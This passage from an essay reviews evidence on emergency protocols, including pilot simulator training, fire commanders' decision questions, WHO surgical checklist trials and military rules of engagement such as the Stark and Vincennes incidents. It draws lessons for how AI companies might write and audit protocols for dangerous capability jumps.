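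Staff may sometimes be right to hesitate before following a protocol. *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* (2017) concerns a heart attack during a caesarean section. Emergency manuals regularly cover heart attacks, and their usual steps include drugs that stop blood from clotting. Those drugs could make a patient who is still on the operating table bleed to death. Each instruction is sound for the case it was written for, but here two cases occur together. An AI company could face a similar conflict if its protocol for a dangerous new cyber capability required it to restrict the model while its engineers were using that model to fix the flaws it had found.

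### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, so experiments on them can show what happens when people know a procedure thoroughly but do not expect to need it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study in which the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator, using emergencies that airlines train for, such as a stall. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly.

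The pilots remembered the procedure and had practised carrying it out, but they had little practice in recognising when to use it, because in training they had usually known what was coming. An AI company that rehearses its protocol by announcing "today the model has crossed the cyber threshold" would train its staff the same way.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested a remedy in 2018. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that few of them flew regularly. Each pilot practised handling engine and rudder failures in 14 short flights, about half an hour in total. Ten of them knew before each flight what would fail, and flew the same scenario several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the types of failure and varied the timing and the wind. Until they had tried each problem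 once, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

The pilots then faced a test that combined the practised failures in a new way. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder almost stopped working. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land, which they had not practised with these failures. Landing was dangerous because, below about 80 knots, the aircraft's controls could no longer counteract the uneven pull of the engines. Adding power in response to a loss of control made the pull more uneven.

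Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in the air. On average, pilots with predictable training had the working engine at 56% of full power as they slowed to 80 knots, compared with 19% for those with varied training. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they named the failures. The varied training seems to have taught pilots how power, speed and control affect one another, so they could work out a landing they had not been shown.

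In a second surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to anything in the training. The pilots with varied training took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Varied practice prepared the pilots for new combinations of problems they had already met, but the researchers found no evidence that it makes people better at handling surprises in general. With groups this small, they could have missed a modest benefit.

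The experiment was brief, and the test came soon after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted. But the result suggests that judging drills by how smoothly they go can be misleading. During practice, the pilots with varied training were slower to identify some of the failures, so an observer would probably have thought them the weaker group.

### Three questions for fire commanders

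The checklists described so far all gave steps for a particular emergency. A protocol can instead set out how to make decisions, which should make it useful in emergencies its writers never imagined. Experiments with British fire officers come closest to testing this.

Klein found in interviews that fire commanders tend to go straight from recognising a situation to acting on it. Researchers later confirmed this with helmet cameras at 33 real incidents in Britain, where commanders who had gathered information were more likely to act at once than to state any plan. Acting at once can be right, but a commander can also send a crew into a building to rescue someone when the smoke shows that the fire is about to flare up explosively.

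Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (2015), trained officers to ask themselves three questions before carrying out a decision:

- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

The training took about an hour, and a comparison group spent the same time on standard training. Both groups watched film of a flood rescue and said what they would do next, but only the first group had to answer with the three questions in mind.

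The officers then took command of staged incidents. In the first experiment, 46 dealt with a house fire, a road collision and a burning skip in virtual reality. In the second, ten officers faced the same three incidents on a training ground with real crews and a fire engine. In the third, 24 officers attended a real fire in a disused accommodation building. Each incident included unexpected events, such as a sharp rise in temperature while someone was still trapped inside.

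In all three experiments, officers with standard training usually went directly from gathering information to acting, as the commanders at real incidents had. Those who had learned the three questions were much more likely to state a plan first. At the real fire, they also predicted how the incident would develop about five times each on average, compared with about once for the other officers. The difference in predictions was not statistically significant on the training ground, though only ten officers took part there.

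The extra thinking did not clearly slow anyone down. Officers with the new training took this long to respond to unexpected events:

| Experiment | Standard training | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 5.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Training ground | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Real fire | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. At the real fire, the officers who used the questions were about a second slower, and the experiment was too small to rule out that the questions caused the delay. A one-second delay could matter in a burning building, but not to an AI company with days to respond.

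Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge the largest gap in their evidence, which is that they did not measure whether the officers made better decisions or communicated better with their crews. An officer can state a plan that is worse than an instinctive response would have been. The researchers also classified the officers' behaviour themselves, and the officers faced the first set of incidents within an hour of their training. The experiments do show that a few general questions can change how even experienced people go about a decision.

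The same questions would work at an AI company with few changes. The company could require an executive who wants to release a model despite a strange test result to write down what they expect to happen, and colleagues could check the prediction within days. As with the fire officers, this would make the reasoning visible, but someone else would have to be willing to challenge it.

### Recent trials and AI assistance

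Newer research has begun to compare protocols with each other. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (2026) compares hospital teams that trained to treat severe injuries using either a checklist or an algorithm, a branching set of instructions. Both kinds of training improved the teams' shared understanding of their roles and how to work together by similar amounts. For that purpose, the format of the document may matter less than practising with it as a team.

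Emergency medicine has also started to use language models for training. They can write new scenarios, play patients or missing team members, and suggest questions for the discussion afterwards. According to the review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026), most studies of AI-supported simulation so far are pilots or proofs of concept. The main attraction is that staff could rehearse rare emergencies more often, with less of their teachers' time. Given the Delft results, practising many varied scenarios could be more useful than repeating a few standard ones.

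Teams may consult a model during an emergency, but *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (2026) warns that good results on diagnostic tasks in controlled conditions may not carry over to settings with time pressure and teamwork. At an AI company facing a sudden capability jump, the most capable adviser available may also be the model whose safety is in doubt, so a protocol should specify in advance whether staff may consult it.

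### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators are good at measuring whether people follow a protocol and how fast they act, but worse at predicting whether people will use one at all. Among the Swedish staff who had tried the checklists, 94% said they would use them in a real case. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a survey in which almost 80% of respondents gave a similar answer about cognitive aids, yet their own trainees used one less than a fifth of the time. An AI company should therefore put little weight on its executives' assurances that they would follow the framework.

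Neither the participants nor their hospitals had anything to gain by ignoring the instructions, either. The trials therefore measure the lapses that if-then plans are meant to prevent, but not how teams respond to the temptation that worried Schelling. Cohen-Hatton and Honey add that simulated incidents lack the danger and moral pressure of real ones.

The time available also differs. The Swedish simulations lasted at most 15 minutes, and much of the benefit came from sparing people the effort of remembering and looking things up. Staff at an AI company would have days or weeks, enough time to read the protocol carefully but also to argue about whether it applies.

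Emergencies that no checklist covers are the hardest to simulate, because experimenters need to know the right response to score a team. They therefore usually stage emergencies that experts already understand. Even in the Delft test, which was partly new to the pilots, the researchers had worked out the solutions beforehand. The word-spotting experiment suggested that a protocol may make people slower to notice a danger its writers overlooked, but none of these simulations tested this by giving teams a checklist and then an emergency missing from it.

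Real emergencies would be a better test, but they are rare, and withholding a checklist from half of the patients would be hard to justify. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) describes a plan to study a manual during real cases in an emergency department. For now, the evidence on whether checklists save lives comes mainly from routine surgery, where hospitals can compare thousands of operations.

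## Surgical checklists in real hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It is meant for every operation, unlike the crisis checklists that teams tried in simulators. Thousands of hospitals adopted it within a few years, so researchers could compare how patients fared with and without it.

The checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three pauses:

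- At sign in, before the anaesthetic, at least the nurse and the anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, what operation the patient has agreed to and where on the body it will be. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- At time out, just before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
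- At sign out, before the patient leaves the room, the nurse reads out the name of the procedure, confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and reports any faulty equipment. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then go over their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

Peter Pronovost, a critical-care physician at Johns Hopkins, explains in Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* that checklists improve recall and make the minimum expectations clear. They should also help junior staff speak up. *Checklists* (2009), a review in the journal *Critical Care*, credits them with "democratizing knowledge". If everyone knows that the patient should have had antibiotics by now, a nurse can point out the omission without questioning the surgeon's skill. A tester at an AI lab who has to tell an executive that a required check is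 missing would benefit in the same way.

### Deaths and complications in four studies

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, ran the first test in eight hospitals, from a university hospital in Seattle to a district hospital in rural Tanzania. At each hospital they followed several hundred patients, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and then followed several hundred more. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (about 56 deaths to 32), and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

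Teams also skipped fewer steps. They gave antibiotics correctly to 83% of the patients who needed them, up from 56%, and confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud in 92% of cases, up from 54%. But this cannot explain the whole improvement. One hospital was already completing all six of the tracked safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure did not change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Its teams may have communicated better, which the researchers could not measure, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

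By the time the study's results appeared, four countries had already set up national programmes to use the checklist in every operating room, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The surgeon Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklist.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that used a stronger design, called a stepped wedge. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist and adopted it in random order, a few weeks apart. During the rollout, some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, which helped the researchers separate its effect from any general trend.

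After hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4%, including operations where staff skipped some or all of it. When staff completed all three parts, the rate was 11.5%. Patients went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises this trial because the two patient groups differed and the main result excludes operations where staff did not complete the checklist. The first objection has some force because orthopaedic operations, which had fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, rose from 33% of the sample to 55%. However, after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, the patient's health and other factors, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without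 the checklist. The 12.4% figure largely resolves the second objection.

The most discouraging result came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

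The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues saw. Much of that earlier improvement came from hospitals in poorer countries. In the pilot's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

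Haynes also led a study of South Carolina, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). All the state's hospitals could join a twelve-step programme to introduce the checklist, and 14 completed it. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in those hospitals and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the state's 44 others. After adjustment, the changes in the two groups' death rates differed by 22%. About a quarter of that difference comes from the rise at the other hospitals, and that rise could be due to chance.

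| Place | Deaths without the checklist | Deaths with it | Complications without it | Complications with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| South Carolina (14 hospitals) | 3.38% | 2.84% | Not reported | Not reported |

Only the change within each row is informative, because the studies covered different kinds of patients and counted different complications. About 60% of the Ontario patients went home the same day, for example, while the South Carolina study covered only inpatients. The Norwegian researchers counted minor complications as well as major ones.

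### Births and intensive care

Two large randomised trials tested checklists outside surgery, and neither found that they saved lives.

*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports on the BetterBirth trial, which covered 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh and more than 157,000 births. In half the facilities, nurses trained as coaches visited about 42 times over eight months to help staff use a checklist of 28 practices, such as washing their hands and taking the mother's blood pressure.

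After two months of coaching, birth attendants carried out 73% of the practices that observers measured, compared with 42% in facilities without it. Yet a mother or baby died or the mother had a serious complication in 15.1% of births with the programme and 15.3% without it. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, later found that more frequent coaching was associated with better adherence but not with better health.

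Semrau and colleagues reject the conclusion that the practices don't matter, since evidence supports each one. They suggest that adherence may have remained too low, because even with coaching, staff followed proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. The programme also supplied no clinical training, medicines or equipment. Attendants measured blood pressure more often, which helps only if someone can act on the result, but they did not give more magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

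The new habits also faded. Staff used the checklist at admission in 57% of births while the coaches visited twice a week, but in only 17% four months after the visits stopped.

*Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention with Daily Round Checklists*, by Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 118 Brazilian intensive care units to usual care or to a daily checklist, with set goals and reminders to doctors about 11 aspects of care. Of the 6,761 patients, 32.9% died in hospital in the checklist group and 34.8% in the usual-care group. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the difference disappeared. Staff in the checklist group thought that teamwork and the safety climate had improved, so people who use a protocol may believe it has made care safer even when patients do no better.

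The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, notes that the intervention lasted only six months and had limited success in changing care. The trial is therefore better evidence about this way of introducing a checklist than about what would happen if every unit followed one.

### What the records show and what teams do

Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect checklist use, with the provincial figure never falling below 98% after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such numbers in an editorial published with the study. Typically, someone at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Because the ministry then published the hospital's score, the hospital had an obvious reason to count incomplete checklists as complete.

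*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations, all from one operating room in 2021, with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed only 47%.

In the same videos, every team held the sign in and the time out, and 80% held the sign out. A hospital that counted only whether these pauses took place could truthfully have reported nearly perfect compliance, even though teams left out more than half of the items and, on average, about a quarter of the people in the room didn't stop what they were doing.

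One operating room is a small sample, but other observers have found the same kind of gap. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained observers into ten Colorado hospitals that described the checklist as standard practice. In 854 observations, teams often did not fully comply with it. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

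At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall for other patients. But teams may skip a checklist because the patient is already dying and there is no time, and Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the pattern. The Dutch result therefore does not establish that full use would have improved Ontario's results.

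Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed 3,702 operations from one of the Norwegian hospitals (*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, 2019). Before the hospital introduced the checklist, 55% of patients received antibiotics before the incision. Afterwards, 69% did when teams used every part of the checklist, but only 46% did when teams used none of it. Skipping the checklist can't explain why these teams did worse than teams did before it was introduced, so they were probably handling more difficult or hurried cases. For this reason, studies that compare people who follow a protocol with people who don't will often exaggerate its benefit.

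The design of the form may encourage box-ticking. Catchpole (2015) compares medical checklists with those for an Airbus A319, whose 13 normal and emergency checklists all fit on one folded, laminated sheet. The Airbus checklists average seven tasks each, with no more than three words per task. They have no boxes to tick and no space for a signature, so the crew can't fill in a form without doing the tasks.

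### Why results differ between hospitals

The South Carolina and Norwegian hospitals put much more work into introducing the checklist than Ontario required. The South Carolina hospitals adapted the list to their own needs, according to Healthcare IT News' *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths*. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues placed project team members in the operating rooms to give advice. They met the surgical teams after two weeks and again after two months, and put up posters outside the operating rooms showing how often staff used the checklist. Ontario required no formal team training. When the South Carolina results came out, Gawande told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box".

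*Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) made a broader version of this argument before most of these studies appeared. It discussed the Keystone project in Michigan, which had sharply reduced catheter bloodstream infections in 103 intensive care units. The press credited "simple checklists", as Nichols recounts in *Reality Check for Checklists*. Two of the 2009 article's four authors had worked on Keystone, and they disagreed. The project had also secured resources from hospital managers, shifted power relations, connected units facing the same problems, and told staff how they were doing. *Checklists ain't all* (2010), a post on a blog about running a hospital, quotes their three requirements for safer care: simplify what people have to do, measure outcomes and report them back, and improve the culture.

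The 2009 pilot fits this account better than its reputation suggests. Haynes and colleagues first told each hospital where its care was deficient, and three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. That change would probably have prevented some infections even if nobody had read the checklist aloud.

One good reply is that 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals reported a special educational programme or other effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and so were presumably keener, did no better than the rest. Another is that BetterBirth had coaches, local champions, feedback and the support of managers, but still did not improve patients' health. Introducing a checklist carefully seems to get people to use it, but whether patients benefit also depends on what the staff are able to do.

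Chance and general trends account for some of the disagreement too. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, complications fell significantly at six after the checklist arrived and rose significantly at three. About five would have shown a significant change by chance alone. Any of the six could have published a before-and-after study reporting success, while the three would have had little reason to publish. Surgical results also tend to improve over time, which makes almost any new measure look good in a before-and-after study.

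Haynes and colleagues tried to limit this problem by finishing within a year, and found that results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. But they began collecting data again in the first week of checklist use, when the novelty and attention were greatest. South Carolina's comparison group helps control for general trends, and deaths in the two groups had followed similar paths before the programme began. Still, hospitals able to finish a twelve-step programme may also have been improving in other ways.

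In a reply published by Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, and worried that the study would harm patients. They were not neutral, since at least one of them had spent years promoting the checklist across the country. Urbach and colleagues had already answered some of the objections in the original article. They argued that their method was much the same as that of the studies that found large benefits, and that a general trend towards safer surgery should have made the checklist look better than it was.

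Reviewers have not settled whether the WHO checklist improves outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* describes a second randomised trial, of 700 patients at a hospital in India, in which deaths and bleeding fell but the total complication rate did not. *Safety of surgery*, based on a May 2023 search of medical databases, found only three pooled analyses of the checklist that were suitable for assessment. The checklist seems to help most where care is poorest. In the pilot's lower-income hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. However, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that acceptance is still limited in developing countries.

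The evidence supports a modest benefit when teams actually use the checklist and have the means to act on it. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that it reduces complications. The effect on deaths is less certain, and a well-run hospital would probably see a smaller reduction than the near-halving in the pilot.

### From operating rooms to AI companies

Surgery is a much easier setting for a protocol than a sudden capability jump. Operations are frequent, doctors understand most of what can go wrong, and a hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has survived. An AI company that holds a model back may never find out whether the model was dangerous.

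The surgical checklist also takes little time to follow. In Norway it did not measurably lengthen operations, yet staff skipped some or all of it 27% of the time, even with the project team on hand to help. Labs will be more tempted to skip steps when a protocol delays a finished model, though boredom should matter less.

However often a protocol is used, people can complete its paperwork without following it. A hospital can accurately count its surgical pauses without showing whether staff used them to do the checks. Similarly, an AI company could accurately report in a system card that it ran every required test, but readers still wouldn't know whether the testers had enough time to draw out the model's full ability, or whether executives saw the results before deciding to release it.

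Hospitals discovered the gap between recorded and actual checklist use by sending in observers and cameras. An AI company could similarly let an outsider read the test logs, check when each result arrived and when the company made its decision, and attend the meeting in between. It could also give decision-makers a short list of instructions and have someone else record what they did, as airlines do. That record would be more believable if it sometimes showed a missed step. Checklist use came with fewer complications in Norway, where compliance was 73%, but not in Ontario, where it was 98%.

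## Military rules of engagement: field data and accident inquiries

The evidence on rules of engagement comes from courts martial, casualty counts and accident inquiries, because nobody can run a trial in which half the ships in a war zone sail without rules. It is weaker than the evidence on checklists, but it concerns a harder kind of decision. A sailor watching a dot on a radar screen has to judge what it is, while a nurse can find out whether a patient has had antibiotics. People may die if the sailor mistakes a harmless aircraft for a threat or misses a real one.

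### How the rules are built

The United States issued its standing rules of engagement in June 2005, and they were still in force in 2020. Much of the text is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains their structure and reprints some of the unclassified parts.

Under the rules, unit commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people or property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and people at any level may decide that an attack is imminent from the facts they have at the time. They may then use enough force to respond decisively. They should try to calm the situation first if they have time, but they don't have to.

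Senior authorities can also declare a whole force hostile. Troops may then shoot its members on sight unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. Troops no longer have to judge what a person is doing, only whether the person belongs to that force. A lab could similarly decide in advance that every model above a certain size gets strong safeguards, so that nobody would have to interpret an ambiguous test result first.

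Other measures cover force used to carry out a mission. Commanders need permission from the president, the defence secretary or a regional commander to use some weapons and tactics. Commanders on the scene may use any other weapon they have unless a superior has restricted it. They must notify the defence secretary if they tighten rules the secretary has approved, which is sensible because too much caution can also get people killed.

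In recent wars, US forces have added steps called escalation of force. At a checkpoint, these may include signs, loudspeakers, barriers, lasers and warning shots. They give a driver the chance to stop, and the driver's reaction helps soldiers judge whether the car is a threat. A lab could choose its early responses to a strange test result in the same way, starting with whichever easy step would help it learn the most about the model.

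The same basic structure applies outside foreign wars. *Response to Questions asked during the Informational Hearing* (2025), a document for Oregon legislators, sets out rules that also let soldiers defend themselves against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a common framework for forces from several countries. The US handbook recommends this framework for joint exercises because allies often understand self-defence differently.

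### Training soldiers in a few principles

Martins (1994), an Army lawyer, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* that the US Army relied too much on written rules, and called its approach "legislative". Headquarters wrote many rules, rewrote them for each mission and prosecuted people who broke them, as if soldiers could consult the text when they needed it. But people can hold only about five to nine items in working memory, and under stress they fall back on familiar patterns.

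He proposed teaching every soldier four default rules long before any mission, with repeated practice in varied scenarios. Their initials spell RAMP:

- Return fire with aimed fire.
- Anticipate attack, but use force first only if there are clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the amount of force, if time and circumstances permit.
- Protect only human life, and property the commander has designated, with deadly force.

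Commanders could add to these defaults, for example by declaring a force hostile, but would not write a new set for each operation.

Martins took some of his evidence from Somalia, where Marines carried a card that gave them the right to defend themselves against "attacks or threats of attack". But one sergeant said in a sworn statement that he had been told not to fire at civilians unless they fired first.

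Marines in Mogadishu had to judge for themselves whether a person was a threat, because their rules of engagement could not settle that question. In February 1993, two marines travelling through the city under the same rules shot at young Somalis within two days of each other. One fired buckshot from a grenade launcher after a youth snatched his sunglasses, and a court martial convicted him of assault. The other, who had heard reports of adults giving grenades to children, shot and killed a boy who ignored warnings and reached into the vehicle, apparently holding a small box. The authorities dismissed the charges against him.

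Prosecutions also affected how other soldiers understood the rules. After a court martial convicted a soldier of negligent homicide for killing a fleeing Somali civilian, an Army colonel reported that some troops were reluctant to fire even when fired at. It took weeks to correct this. The Army later set the conviction aside. If an AI company punished someone for a false alarm, its staff would probably learn more from the punishment than from the company's framework.

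Martins argued the proposal well but did not test it. The handbook now matches much of it, warning that nobody can consult a pocket card in a crisis and recommending staged encounters in which role players gradually become more threatening. Still, training doesn't make up for unclear rules. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) contends that many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers deploy with an incomplete understanding of self-defence, partly because the 2005 rules define it imprecisely.

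### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive to reduce civilian deaths. He told leaders to limit air strikes and artillery fire against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for them in self-defence if they had no other way to counter the threat. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and expected troops to internalise his intent.

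The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year, and the website iCasualties counted deaths among international troops:

| Deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians, from international and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Civilians, from air strikes (included above) | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians, from insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
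| International troops | 295 | 521 | 711 |

Civilian deaths caused by international and government forces fell by 47% in two years, while those caused by insurgents rose by 79%, so a decline in fighting cannot explain the fall. The directive probably helped, but earlier commanders had also issued orders to protect civilians, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the directive's effect from that of the earlier orders.

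Critics said the directive put troops at greater risk. Deaths among international troops more than doubled, but the number of troops also roughly doubled, and many moved into areas the Taliban held. Roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths, and more air strikes on houses would have prevented few of those. The totals don't show whether some soldiers died because of the directive.

Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, argue that restraint has military value because an army that harms civilians loses local support and information. In an earlier study with two colleagues, they estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed two civilians led to about six more violent incidents in the district over the next six weeks. If so, restraint may protect troops overall. But soldiers who go without an air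 strike face the added risk immediately, and most of the benefit goes to other people later. This is a good reason to settle the rule before the fighting starts, though it also makes soldiers likely to resent the rule.

People further down the chain of command may also apply a rule more strictly than its author intended. In September 2009, five Americans died after an ambush in the Ganjgal valley, where troops asked for artillery support and did not receive enough. Survivors blamed the new rules, but military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the battalion's headquarters. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he forbade subordinate commanders to tighten the directive without his approval.

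*The Law of War*, an essay from the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society, makes the critics' case that strict rules stop soldiers from acting. One of its examples is a sergeant whom the Army charged with negligent homicide. He and another soldier fired at a figure they believed was about to detonate a bomb or fetch a weapon, and killed a doctor. The rules required them to positively identify a threat before using deadly force. The case is weak evidence that rules cause hesitation, since both men fired and their difficulty was identifying the figure.

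### USS Stark, 1987

Accident inquiries give much more detail about such misjudgements than casualty counts do, so they can help explain how rules fail. They can't show how often rules fail, because navies seldom hold a formal inquiry when a ship correctly holds its fire. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The US Navy (2018) has released much of the inquiry that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed the following month, including part of the rules of engagement then in force.

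Those rules did not require the ship to wait for an attack. They made the commander responsible for protecting it and included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew was to ask an unidentified aircraft to identify itself, repeat the request, warn it and then take stronger steps. Staff had told the officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

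The captain learned about the Iraqi aircraft almost an hour before the attack and told the officer in charge of the operations room to watch it closely. That officer assumed it would fly past. The inquiry reconstructed the last few minutes:

- At 9:03 p.m., with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard warning. The officer told him to wait.
- At 9:05, the fighter turned towards the ship. Nobody in the operations room noticed.
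- At 9:07, the fighter launched its first missile. At about the same time, the officer noticed the turn and ordered a warning.
- At 9:08, the crew sent two warnings, neither in the wording the rules required.
- At 9:09, the first missile hit, followed within 30 seconds by the second.

The crew of the *Stark* had the authority to act, but they never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure because they did not think they were under attack.

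Their assumption had some basis. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and had hit 40 ships, but they usually targeted ships trading with Iran. The Iraqi pilot also misjudged the situation, thinking his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every vessel as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that US tracking data showed the *Stark* 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone.

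People disagreed about whether the rules were partly to blame. Sharp found that they were sufficient for the ship to defend itself. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation", since senior officers had worried more about mines and political incidents than about an air attack. Martins also thought that the long series of graduated steps may have encouraged caution. A tester at an AI company could be in a similar position, with written permission to raise an alarm but clear signs that managers would prefer not to hear one.

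A few days after the attack, the US admiral in the Gulf said that the rules were unchanged and that his ships were not there "to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately", as The Press reported in *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). Commanders later revised the rules. The new version required ships to begin warning aircraft at a greater distance and listed specific signs of hostile intent, including moving into a position from which an aircraft could fire a missile at the ship. The Navy also reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that both would leave the service.

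### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings.

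| What the crew reported | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter | It was transmitting the code that Bandar Abbas had assigned to the flight |
| It had left the civilian air corridor | It stayed inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |
| It was descending towards the ship | It was climbing, and had reached 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |

The first error probably came from an instrument for reading aircraft identification signals. The operator left it pointed at the airport, where it may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft. Word then spread that the contact was an F-14. A petty officer later called out that it was descending, although his screen showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his screen. He told investigators that he "reacted to people" he had found reliable.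 Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect something reject information that doesn't fit.

The captain had permission to shoot at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not turn away, but he held back. US ships sent repeated warnings and received no answer. He fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away, believing that waiting longer would endanger his ship.

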